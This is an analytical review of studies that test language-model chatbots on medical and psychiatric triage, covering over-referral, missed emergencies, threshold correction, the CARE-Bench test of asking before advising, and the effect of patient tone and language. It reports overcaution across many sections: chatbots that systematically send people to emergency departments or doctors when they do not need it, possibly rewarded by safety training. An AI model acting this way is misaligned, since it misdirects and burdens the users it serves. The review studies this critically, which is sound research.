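| A: no new appointment | 194 | 211 | 15 | 0 | 46.2% |
| B: within a week | 0 | 82 | 312 | 25 | 19.6% |
| C: within 24–48 hours | 0 | 0 | 220 | 200 | 52.4% |
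| D: emergency | 0 | 0 | 23 | 392 | 94.5% |

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were over-referrals. In the other 23, or 5.5% of all emergency trials, the chatbots placed an emergency at level C. About 95% of the over-referrals were off by only one level, and no chatbot sent a level A case to the emergency department.

Level B was by far the hardest. Four chatbots got none of its 28 cases right, and five more did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy ranged from 42.0% for GPT-4o to 71.8% for Grok-4.

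There are three places to cut this scale in two, and they give quite different pictures.

| Decision | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a new or earlier appointment | 100% | 46% | 85% |
| Needs to be seen within 48 hours | 100% | 58% | 70% |
| Needs emergency care now | 94% | 82% | 64% |

As in other vignette tests, the mix of cases inflates the precision figures, and it also affects specificity at the emergency threshold. Nearly all the false alarms came from level C cases, which the chatbots sent to the emergency department almost half the time, so a population with a smaller share of these cases would produce fewer false alarms per person.

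The low rate of missed emergencies contrasts with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, which came from two difficult medical scenarios. In the psychiatric test, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 accounted for 14 of the 23 misses, and seven chatbots had none. The misses also clustered by case. Seven of the 15 chatbots missed a patient whose panic disorder had led to complete collapse. This patient had not eaten or drunk enough for five days and could not stay safe alone. In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot described this kind of collapse or continuing harm but still chose level C, often because the person had no suicidal plan or was not violent. That looks more like poor judgment of particular cases than a threshold set slightly too high.

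Defining the four levels for the chatbots may have primed them to look for danger, so the researchers repeated the test with a plainer prompt that asked for one sentence of advice and did not mention triage levels. A language model then assigned each answer to a level. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 58.9%. Over-referrals still made up 39.6% of answers and under-triage only 1.4%, so the bias does not depend on making a chatbot choose a letter.

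Definitions helped more in another psychiatric task. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compared tools for grading suicide risk in 516 posts from an online forum. OpenAI's moderation service, which companies use to detect harmful content, separated high from low risk well but put too many posts in the most serious category. Its macro F1, an accuracy score that gives each of the four categories equal weight, was 0.395. General language models reached 0.562 when given a psychiatrist's definitions of each category. Part of that gap arises because the moderation service was not designed to grade risk.

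### Older and newer models

The test included more than one generation of the same chatbot line from four companies. The over-referral rates below, calculated from the published counts, cover only levels A to C, where over-referral is possible.

| Models, older to newer | Accuracy | Over-referral | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5%, 57.1% | 48%, 57% | 2, 0 |
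| GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 42.0%, 45.5%, 42.9% | 77%, 73%, 76% | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.9%, 67.9% | 76%, 42% | 0, 1 |
| Grok-3, Grok-4 | 65.0%, 71.8% | 44%, 36% | 2, 1 |

Google's models improved most. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 14 of the 28 level A cases and none of the 28 level B cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 26 and 13. OpenAI's models barely changed over three generations, and Anthropic's newer Sonnet over-referred more than its predecessor but missed fewer emergencies. Newer models therefore did not always over-refer less. The changes in missed emergencies, at most two per company, are too small to interpret.

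### Similar rankings with different cut-offs

A chatbot that always answered one level too high, and gave D to both C and D cases, would be right only about emergencies, which make up 25% of this test. But it would never rate a less urgent case above a more urgent one, so its errors would come almost entirely from where it set the cutoffs between urgency levels.

To see how far this described the real chatbots, Weilnhammer and colleagues first measured how well each one ranked cases, using Kendall's tau-b. This statistic is based on whether the chatbot put pairs of cases at different levels in the right order, with an adjustment for ties. It is 1 for perfect order and 0 for no relationship. The imaginary chatbot would score 0.91 despite its 25% accuracy. The real ones scored between 0.785 and 0.867, so they varied less in ranking than in accuracy, and the chatbots that ranked cases best were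 not reliably the most accurate.

The researchers fitted cumulative-link models, which assume that a chatbot places each case on a continuous scale of urgency and that three cut-offs divide this scale into the four levels. Chatbots can differ in their cut-offs or in their slope, which is how steeply their estimates rise with true urgency and reflects how well they tell the levels apart. Allowing each chatbot its own cut-offs made the model fit the answers much better. Allowing each its own slope as well brought no detectable improvement (p = 0.59). The chatbots therefore differed mostly in their cut-offs, though 112 cases could be too few to reveal modest differences in how well they rank cases by urgency.

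Finally, the researchers tried to correct the thresholds. For each chatbot, they looked for the relabeling rule that gave the highest accuracy, such as reading every B as an A and every C as a B. A rule could merge levels but not reverse their order. They fitted the rules to the original messages, then applied them unchanged to answers about new versions that GPT-5.4 had written. Two chatbots were no longer available. Accuracy rose for all 13 others, from 51.4% to 68.2% on average, and none recognized fewer emergencies.

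This is good evidence that much of the error was systematic. If the chatbots had chosen levels haphazardly, no fixed rule could have corrected so many answers. It is weaker evidence that relabeling would work in practice, because the new messages described the same 112 cases. Repeated answers to one message were already highly consistent, so a rule that worked for one description of a patient was likely to work for another. Having only 35 possible rules per chatbot limited the risk of fitting random quirks. A bigger concern is that the best rule depends on having equal numbers of cases at each level, and real users' cases will not be evenly split.

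Relabeling answers can also worsen under-triage without changing emergency sensitivity. GPT-4o chose level C for at least 25 of the 28 level B cases and for ten level C cases. Treating its C answers as B corrects at least 25 answers but tells ten people who should be seen within two days that they can wait a week. The published counts imply that the most accurate rule relabels C as B for at least ten of the 15 chatbots. This change would also move some missed emergencies from a two-day wait to a week, but emergency sensitivity would stay the same because they already counted as missed. A rule that gave more weight to under-triage would probably relabel fewer answers.

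Relabeling must treat every C from a chatbot alike, but an estimated probability for each case would allow finer distinctions. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using the medical vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study. They asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a recommendation.

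The models' probabilities ranked cases very well, with areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve of 0.95 to 0.99, but their recommendations still reflected different thresholds. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught between 94% and 100% of emergencies and sent between 12% and 28% of other patients to the emergency department. Telling a model how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary referral generally moved its threshold in the requested direction. GPT and DeepSeek models followed this instruction closely when they reasoned before answering. Claude models shifted their thresholds less than asked, and some small models without reasoning hardly shifted theirs.

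Yamin and colleagues also suggest that a hospital could review a sample of its own cases and choose the probability cut-off that best fits its priorities. Most of the models gave poorly calibrated probabilities, but this approach could still work if they ranked cases well. However, all 64 emergencies used to calculate the 0.95 to 0.99 range were variants of the asthma and ketoacidosis scenarios. With textbook emergencies and borderline cases included, the range fell to 0.88 to 0.94. The study also considered only the emergency decision, so it does not show that models can rank cases well when the choice is between staying at home and seeing a doctor.

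Both studies have ties to Microsoft, which sells a health chatbot. Two of the psychiatric study's researchers work at Microsoft and own its stock, a third is a contractor, and the doctors' ratings were part of the company's product development. Two of the four researchers on the other study work at Microsoft, and its first author did the research as an intern there. Copilot was not among the 15 chatbots, so the psychiatric study did not directly make the company's product look good. Still, the finding that the fault can be fixed by adjusting a threshold is convenient for Microsoft, and a replication on new cases by a group with no ties to the company would be more useful than another analysis of the same cases.

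### Missed emergencies against over-referral

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-refer more. Weilnhammer and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.73 between the chatbots' rankings on the two measures, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings.

This figure partly reflects how over-referral is calculated. The measure subtracts under-triage, so each missed emergency automatically lowers a chatbot's apparent tendency to over-refer. When only over-referrals at levels A to C are counted, the published counts give a correlation of about −0.6. The relationship is still clear but weaker, and it is based on 15 chatbots with between zero and eight misses each.

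One would expect this pattern from chatbots with similar rankings but different thresholds. However, the correlation compares different chatbots, so it does not show what would happen if a developer adjusted one of them. The trade-off also varies between chatbots. Grok-4 missed one of 26 emergencies and over-referred 36% of the less urgent cases, while Qwen3 missed eight of 28 and over-referred 58%. A difference in threshold alone cannot explain why Grok-4 did better on both measures.

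Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that the low thresholds come from training data full of stories of deterioration, or from safety training that rewards caution, but they did not test either idea.

### How firm the reference answers are

The 50 doctors agreed with one another only moderately. Two doctors rating the same case chose the same level 63.1% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.50, compared with 0.90 for the three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study, who had worked from shared guidelines. A chatbot and a doctor agreed almost as often as two doctors did, 58.2% of the time. Agreement was lowest for levels B and C, where the chatbots also did worst.

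At least three-quarters of the doctors chose the same level for 62 of the 112 cases. Their choice matched the reference answer in 52 of these and was more urgent in the other ten. On the 62 cases, the chatbots' over-referral rate was 36.1% against the reference answers but 23.1% against the doctors' choices, a drop of more than a third. Even against the doctors' choices, the chatbots made 214 over-referrals and only 37 under-triage errors. The chatbots' particular weakness at level B is harder to confirm, because the doctors clearly agreed on that level for only six cases.

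Psychiatrists might have judged urgency differently. The study recorded a specialty for 12 of the 50 doctors, and only one of those was a psychiatrist. The doctors spent an average of less than two minutes on each case.

Emergency staff face similar difficulties with real patients. In *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale*, Foster, Grupp‐Phelan and colleagues (2026) had two nurses independently rate children who arrived at American emergency departments with behavioral symptoms. The intraclass correlation between the nurses' ratings was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.70 when both nurses had more than seven years of triage experience.

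Staff also seem to set a low threshold for urgency. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) classified 57% of 74,564 such visits as over-triaged and 8% as under-triaged. Staff had put more than 80% of the children in the second-highest of five categories, as the triage handbook recommends for any child who is a danger to themselves or others. But the 57% is a poor benchmark for chatbots because it depends on vital signs, pain and emergency treatment. A suicidal teenager with a normal pulse, no severe pain and no need for emergency medication counts as over-triaged.

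A more basic limit is that the messages were so complete. Few people in a crisis write 560 orderly words that include every fact a psychiatrist would want, so the chatbots' good ranking of cases may depend on having all the facts at once. The review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found that 13 of 14 studies of clinical decision support also used written cases.

One test of general emergency triage gives reason for doubt. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) had six models judge urgency as a simulated nurse-patient conversation unfolded, starting with the main complaint. On a measure of agreement that penalizes large errors more than small ones, three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on 50 of these conversations, while the best model scored 0.295. The clinicians waited for later parts of the conversation before settling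 on an urgency level.

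## CARE-Bench: when the model should ask before advising

A chatbot can ask a question before giving advice, but the main tests of ChatGPT Health and of psychiatric triage did not allow this. Hua and colleagues built CARE-Bench to test whether models ask when they have too little information to give advice. The benchmark treats asking as an action that can be right or wrong, like any triage disposition.

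### Four actions, and cases told in stages

At each point in a case, the reference answer is one of four actions:

- asking for the facts needed to choose a level of care
- self-care, including watching for changes
- non-urgent care from a professional
- urgent care, meaning the same day or an emergency department

The researchers based the 500 cases on online medical consultations, mock primary care appointments and patient messages for which clinicians had written follow-up questions. They rewrote each case as one to three messages that reveal the facts in stages. In one case, the patient's first message describes severe abdominal pain a couple of weeks earlier, frequent urination and lingering back pain. The second message adds that a clinic found blood in the urine but no infection, and that the patient nearly faints when standing up. By then the reference answer is urgent care.

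In CARE-Bench, the right action often changes as the facts come out. The model should ask a question after 281 of the 500 opening messages and recommend urgent care after 121 of the 168 third messages.

At each stage, the model receives everything the patient has disclosed so far in a single message and replies in its own words. The next message is the same whatever the model asks. CARE-Bench can therefore test whether a model recognizes that it should ask, but not whether its questions are good.

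GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then classifies each reply by the strongest action it tells the patient to take now. Warnings about symptoms the patient has not reported do not count as urgent advice. A reply that recommends a visit and also asks questions counts as a recommendation to visit.

### "I feel dizzy. What should I do?"

Hua and colleagues asked ChatGPT this question in May 2026. The reply began with self-care advice to sit or lie down, sip water, and eat something light after a missed meal. It then listed a dozen symptoms, from chest pain to loss of coordination, that should prompt a call to 911 if they accompany the dizziness. It went on to give some common causes and ended with four questions, including whether the room was spinning and whether the user could walk steadily.

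Most of the reply is sound medical information, but the user has to work out which part applies. The reference answer is to ask questions and give brief safety precautions, but the reply leaves its questions until the end. It also recommends calling 911 if the dizziness is "new/severe". Someone who became dizzy ten minutes ago could reasonably take that as an instruction to call an ambulance.

### Results with and without a short instruction

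The researchers tested 11 models on 269 messages from 123 held-out cases. Each model answered once with only the patient's text and once with a short added instruction to be brief and safe, give the next action now, put urgent advice first, and ask questions only when it needed the answers to choose an action.

The table shows how often the models chose the right action, averaged across all 11.

| Reference answer | Messages | Patient's text only | With the instruction |
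|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | 74 | 19.0% | 33.5% |
| Self-care | 49 | 54.7% | 45.3% |
| Non-urgent care | 95 | 47.8% | 73.4% |
| Urgent care | 51 | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The models did worst when they should have asked a question before advising. Their most common error was to recommend a non-urgent visit, which they did in 282 of 814 such decisions without the instruction and 338 with it. The number of decisions in which they correctly asked a question also rose, from about 155 to 273. The other errors, premature self-care advice and premature urgent referrals, had a combined drop equal to these two increases.

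Even 33.5% is low, given that the instruction explicitly allowed questions. Its demand for an action "now" may have discouraged them, but the researchers did not test the parts of the instruction separately.

These percentages do not show how many replies contained a question, because a question alongside a referral earns no credit. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the ChatGPT Health vignettes, 37% of free-text answers asked the patient a direct question, including 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 17% of Claude Opus's. Neither CARE-Bench nor that rerun includes the patient's response, and someone who reads "see your doctor this week" followed by two questions may well answer them.

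The instruction made the models more likely to recommend a professional, both to people who needed one and to people who didn't. On average, the share of people who needed a professional but weren't referred to one fell from 31% to 14%, while the share of other people who were referred rose from 41% to 49%. Precision barely changed, rising from about 67% to 68% on this mix of cases.

This shift is hard to interpret because the researchers capped replies at 300 tokens, or roughly 225 words, so a long reply could stop before it reached its recommendation. They flagged replies that were not urgent enough and also looked unfinished, and found 422 without the instruction and 117 with it. The published error rates imply that total under-triage errors fell from about 629 without the instruction to 368 with it. If the flagged replies are excluded, under-triage errors instead rose from about 207 to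 251.

The cap could therefore account for all of the apparent reduction in under-triage, although some unfinished replies would not have recommended care even if completed. It could also have cut off unnecessary referrals at the ends of long replies, making the uninstructed models look better on self-care cases than they were. A rerun with a higher cap would show how much the instruction changed the advice and how much it just made replies short enough to finish.

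### GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro

The next table gives each model's results with the instruction. "Missed care" is the share of people needing a professional who were not advised to see one. "Unnecessary care" is the share of messages calling for a question or self-care for which the model recommended a professional.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed care | Unnecessary care | Urgent cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
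| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.9% | 17.8% | 35.0% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 4.1% | 51.2% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.1% | 4.8% | 48.0% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.7% | 7.5% | 43.1% | 21.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.0% | 8.9% | 55.3% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 60.2% | 4.1% | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56.9% | 3.4% | 57.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.1% | 5.5% | 56.9% | 9.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53.5% | 9.6% | 68.3% | 25.5% |
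| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 50.9% | 26.0% | 44.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 46.1% | 63.7% | 14.6% | 37.3% |

Most of the differences in accuracy are too small to rank the models. Training on medical text did not guarantee good triage. MedGemma did about as well as the general models, while HuatuoGPT-o1 missed more than half of the urgent cases.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini Pro made nearly opposite errors. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases of any model, but it recommended a professional in more than half of the cases that did not call for one. Gemini Pro did so in only 14.6% of those cases, but it failed to recommend a professional to nearly two-thirds of the people who needed one.

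Gemini Pro also asked far more often than the average model. When the reference answer is to ask, CARE-Bench counts any other action as too urgent. Only about 30 of Gemini Pro's 269 replies were too urgent, so it must have asked in at least 44 of the 74 cases that called for a question. But it struggled to move from asking to advising. In the public half of the test set, its accuracy was 43.0% over all stages but 33.9% on the last message of each case, when the patient had disclosed everything. GPT-5.5 was more accurate on the last message, at 80.6% compared with 60.0% over all stages.

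Gemini Pro clearly had a higher threshold for referring than GPT-5.5, and it was also worse at distinguishing cases on either side of the boundary for seeing a professional. The separation index $d'$ at that boundary is about 1.4 for GPT-5.5 and 0.7 for Gemini Pro. The length cap may explain some of Gemini Pro's missed care, but the researchers flagged only 61 of its 538 replies across both conditions.

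### A referral before the history and one after it

CARE-Bench's "unnecessary care" combines referrals made despite a complete and harmless history with referrals made before the model had enough information to judge. With the instruction, the models made about 657 unnecessary referrals, of which 338, just over half, were premature non-urgent referrals.

The first mistake is in judging known facts, and raising the referral threshold may correct it. A higher threshold helps much less with the second. If a model is told only that someone feels dizzy, its risk estimate has to be the same whether the person is having a stroke or has skipped a meal, so no threshold can separate the two cases. Asking about weakness, speech and food takes perhaps a minute of typing and changes the estimates.

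A premature referral can still turn out to be right. Clinicians in the source material recommended professional care in 402 cases and no professional care in 80, so many of the patients referred too early would probably have needed a visit anyway. The researchers chose that mix deliberately, and ordinary users are likely to include more people who can stay at home. A premature referral can also understate the urgency, and a routine appointment would be dangerously slow for the dizzy person with a stroke.

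Hua and colleagues worry that early advice ends the exchange, because someone who already has an answer may not mention the fact that would have changed it. A question can also end the exchange, since a frightened or exhausted person may not reply. That risk is a good reason to put a short warning next to the question when a possible cause is dangerous, but a weaker reason to refer everyone whose first message is short.

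The models were more accurate once they had the whole history. With the instruction, average accuracy in the public half was 73.9% on final messages and 58.4% across all stages. Part of this difference comes from the design, since final messages seldom call for asking a question, the action the models most often got wrong.

### How firm the "ask" labels are

GPT-5.5 drafted the cases, checked the drafts against their sources, revised them, and later coded the replies of all 11 models, including its own. A doctoral candidate in public health screened the cases that GPT-5.5 flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgment.

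GPT-5.5's coding of the replies was reasonably reliable. Two people independently classified 120 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 95% and 85% of them. Agreement was no higher for OpenAI's models than for the others, and GPT-5.5 ranked eighth of 11 in accuracy, so there is little sign of bias toward OpenAI's models. Replies that mixed questions with low-risk advice, like the one about dizziness, were the hardest to code.

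The labels are a bigger concern. Of the 74 test messages labeled as needing a question, 73 got that label because the case builders judged that an essential fact was missing. Only one label is based directly on what the source clinician recommended. Some family doctors would probably tell a few of these patients to book an appointment and would ask the questions there. The finding that models ask too rarely is convincing as a broad pattern, but the exact figure depends on how much uncertainty one thinks is acceptable when giving advice.

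As in other tests with written cases, the patients are also more orderly than real users. Here they reveal the relevant facts on schedule.

### Whether the questions help

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) told three models to ask the few questions most likely to change their judgment of urgency before giving any advice. The models chose the questions themselves, unlike systems that follow written triage rules. The four test cases opened with messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". Without the instruction, 9 of 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, and with it none did.

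The questions still missed an important fact. Hua and colleagues simulated a patient who revealed facts only when asked. The patient blamed food poisoning for their vomiting but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to ketoacidosis. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it, until the script had the patient mention the skipped insulin. In the leg case, the long car ride that made a blood clot more likely came up in all six conversations. This small demonstration included no harmless cases, so it cannot show whether asking first prevents unnecessary referrals.

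Models are fairly good at interviewing patients when that is their assigned task. In *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), 11 models acted as emergency triage clinicians and questioned simulated patients based on real hospital records. After six questions, every model had uncovered 53% or 54% of the facts the patient could report. After ten, they had uncovered 58% to 68%. GPT-5.6 reached 66.1%, Claude Fable 5 reached 63.9%, and MedGemma 1.5 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, reached 67.7%.

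These results suggest that the low rate of asking in CARE-Bench has more to do with deciding to ask than with thinking of questions. However, this measure gives every fact equal weight, so a model could score well and still miss the insulin. Skill at asking also did not go with skill at judging urgency. Claude Fable 5 was best at assigning urgency from a completed conversation, though several models had uncovered more facts.

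Knowing when to stop asking questions is a separate difficulty. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles and clinical decision trees in which the researchers knew exactly which facts were missing. Models usually noticed that they needed more information but underestimated how much, and often stopped asking too soon. In the clinical problems, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually got every fact.

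Some models instead ask too often. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same 200 partial cases and let them diagnose, ask for one more fact, or hand over to a clinician. The models chose differently in 137 cases. When they had all the evidence but were not told it was complete, Qwen asked for more in half of the cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. The task was diagnosis in synthetic cases, but Qwen's behavior resembles Gemini Pro's in CARE-Bench. Rewarding models simply for asking would encourage this behavior.

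Asking helps little if the answers do not change the advice. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested models on unfolding nurse-patient conversations and found that the first four turns largely determined the models' urgency ratings. Deleting later turns made almost no difference. The models could pick out warning signs from the later turns, yet in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the probability given to the correct level fell as the conversation went on. The models' ratings clustered around the second and third of five levels, so they were too urgent for mild cases and not urgent enough for the most severe.

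The later answers in such conversations do contain useful information. Zhu and colleagues gave the facts from their simulated interviews to a simple statistical classifier. Its accuracy rose as the facts accumulated, reaching 59% by the tenth round, compared with 42% for always choosing the most common level.

The largest test with real users is more encouraging about interviews. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five versions of a Google symptom assistant. In one version the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four interviewed the user about their symptoms, and their lists of possible diagnoses were on average 27.57% more accurate. The researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. They measured diagnosis, not triage, so it is unknown whether the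 interviews would have prevented any unnecessary visits.

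## How patients word their symptoms

Of two people with the same illness, one may write that the pain is really bad and the other that it is probably nothing. A triage system should give both the same advice unless the wording reflects a difference in the illness. Sometimes it does, since how bad a pain feels is itself a symptom. Most triage tests use messages that researchers or language models wrote in a clear, even tone, so they provide little evidence of how systems respond to patients who sound frightened, doubtful or vague.

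### Adding drama or doubt to the same case

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, used GPT-4o to rewrite medical cases and compared how models and physicians reacted. They drew 1,954 original cases from four sources: posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions; messages from cancer patients with summaries of their records; and two sets of exam-style vignettes. The originals and rewrites together made 6,232 scenarios. Ten physicians annotated 2,454 of these about three times each, for a total of 7,356 annotations.

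Two kinds of rewrite swapped or removed the patient's gender. The other two, used only on the forum posts and the cancer patients' messages, changed the tone. A "colorful" version added mild intensifiers such as "really" or "quite", and an "uncertain" version added hedges such as "maybe" or "a bit". These changes were small. In the researchers' example, a woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes writes instead that they "really sometimes hurt".

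The physicians and five models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should come in to be seen, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. The reference answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original text. On that text, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the tone was colorful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points.

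The gender rewrites complicate what looks like strong evidence that a few intensifiers can cause a model to make errors. The table shows accuracy on only the forum posts and cancer messages, calculated from the published breakdown by weighting each source equally.

| | Original text | Gender removed | Colorful tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 89.0% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 80.5% | 80.1% |
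| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.7% | 85.8% | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.4% | 77.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 78.3% | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 77.6% | 76.1% | 75.7% |

Removing the patient's gender hurt the performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 almost as much as making the language more dramatic. Only Qwen2.5 did clearly worse with the dramatic version than with the one that removed gender. Much of the drop may therefore come from rewriting the message at all, regardless of tone. The benchmark does not include a neutral paraphrase, which would have settled the question.

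The physicians' five-point loss is probably an overestimate. On the original text, the researchers scored each physician against a majority that included the physician's own vote, so at least two of the three were marked right on every question. The physicians who read the rewrites had not seen another version of the case and did not have this advantage. GPT-4o also had no vote in the reference answer, so its score on the original text is more impressive than it looks.

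A rewrite can also accidentally change the case, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, the models still lost accuracy: 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama 3.3, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1. The physicians gained 0.8 points, but their stability partly reflects how the researchers selected the cases. That selection is less likely to explain the models' losses. In this subset, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the rewrite used an uncertain tone.

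This filter removed between 9% and 27% of the tone rewrites, depending on the question, because a new panel of three physicians reached a different majority verdict after a few words had changed. Some of these changes in verdict must reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors.

### Whether tone leads to more referrals

In two of the published examples, rewrites that added doubt moved the advice in opposite directions, so a loss of accuracy alone does not show whether models recommended more care or less. In one, a patient blamed stomach pain on a spicy lunch. After GPT-4o inserted words like "might" and "possibly", all five models switched from recommending no tests to recommending some. In the other, a cancer patient had had trouble swallowing for a week, and the physicians wanted the patient seen and tested. In the uncertain version, the patient described "some difficulty" and asked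 whether this was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending both the visit and the tests.

Gourabathina and colleagues separately measured "harm", which mainly reflects missed care, and "overburden", which reflects unnecessary escalation. A model adds to overburden if it rejects home management, or recommends a visit or a test, against the physicians' majority view. The researchers plotted the two rates against each other for each question. Physicians had low rates of both. Most models had higher overburden, and rewriting often increased it. On home management, however, Qwen2.5 had less overburden than several other models but much more harm under some rewrites.

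The study shows overburden rates only in a graph, but they can be roughly estimated for the original text from its figures for plain accuracy and balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). Always giving the more common answer would have been right about 85% of the time. If the more common answer on the visit question was to come in, as seems likely from the mix of cases, Llama 3.3 called in roughly 60% of the people who did not need to be seen, the physicians about 10%, and GPT-4o about 6%. The finding that models over-refer more than physicians does not extend to GPT-4o, at least on this question.

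All five models are now out of date. The closest thing to a newer test is Fraile Navarro and colleagues' rerun of the ChatGPT Health vignettes. When the answer format stayed the same, patient-style wording slightly raised the accuracy of six models from 2026, whereas the older models mostly lost accuracy on rewritten cases. In their first experiment, GPT-5.3 Instant, which they added later, rose from 72.9% to 81.5% with ordinary patient messages, though the answer format also changed. Average accuracy can hide shifts in individual cases, but these results don't suggest that ordinary patient wording makes current models much worse. The rewrites did not try to sound dramatic or doubtful, so the effect of tone on current models is still largely untested.

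### Patients who exaggerate, and patients who write in Japanese

Ignoring tone altogether would be a mistake. "Worst pain ever" might come from someone who exaggerates a minor ailment or from an accurate reporter in a critical state. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, built a test around this ambiguity. Their simulated patients have a fixed condition, and so a fixed correct level of urgency, but may report it accurately, exaggerate it, play it down, or describe it like someone who has read too much about it online. A consistent reasoner would consider how likely each style is and what the messages would mean under it:

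$$P(\text{urgency}\mid\text{messages})=\sum_{\text{style}}P(\text{style}\mid\text{messages})\;P(\text{urgency}\mid\text{messages},\text{style})$$

If earlier messages suggest that a patient exaggerates, "worst pain ever" should raise the estimated urgency less than it otherwise would.

Larger models were better at recognizing the style, but this did not reliably improve their urgency ratings. They tended to rate cases of middling urgency too high or too low. They also rated urgency less well when they took part in the conversation than when they only read the same evidence. The seven models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, had between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They were small and old by 2026 standards, so newer models may be better at adjusting for a style they recognize.

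The language a patient writes in can also change the advice, even with a fairly recent model. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the same complaint of persistent headache, blurred vision and nausea in six languages, 30 times each. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of the English and Arabic runs and in none of the Japanese or Hindi ones. Yet its severity ratings stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 across all six languages.

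The patient's location apparently explains the difference. One sentence placing the patient in the United States raised the emergency rate for non-English messages by up to 76.7 percentage points, and placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 6.7%. Poor translation does not explain the difference, because translating the Japanese message back into English restored roughly the English rate. The model seems to have assessed the illness as equally severe each time but applied a different referral threshold. Some adjustment for location may be reasonable, since countries differ in how quickly people can see a doctor outside an emergency department. It is harder to justify when the model infers the country from the language, because a Japanese speaker may live in Chicago. Wong tested only one set of symptoms, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for others.

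### Real descriptions and textbook cases

Rewriting a case keeps most of its facts, but real patients' messages differ from textbook vignettes in more than tone. Language models used to handle the mildest of these messages very badly. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs in June 2023 and drew from them at random until they had 45 with roughly the mix of symptoms that people enter into symptom checkers. They edited the posts only to correct typing errors and standardize units. Two physicians agreed on a reference answer for each post.

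The researchers then compared results on these posts with those on the 45 vignettes from the 2015 symptom checker audit. The table shows the share of self-care cases that each group got right.

| | Real descriptions | Traditional vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 6% | 19% |
| Laypeople | 35% | 47% |
| Symptom checkers | 47% | 32% |

The language models were the November 2023 versions of GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2, PaLM 2 and Pi, all long superseded. Their two percentages correspond to 4 correct answers out of 65 and 14 out of 75. The published analysis gives this difference a standard error of practically zero, which is not credible for so few answers. A simple comparison of the counts gives a p-value of about 0.03, and even this treats five models' answers to the same post as independent. The drop is plausible but less certain than the published significance level suggests.

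The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two sets describe different illnesses. The traditional vignettes also include some examination findings, which forum posts rarely contain. One vignette describes a swollen eyelid and adds that the rest of the eye looks normal. Objective data of this kind made ChatGPT Health much more likely to recommend staying at home.

Symptom checkers did better on the real cases, which suggests that those cases were not simply harder. Symptom checkers take most of their information from structured questions, so a patient's phrasing probably affects them less. But the comparison favors them, because two people entered each real case and the researchers counted it as correct if either of them got the right advice. The traditional results also came from an older test.

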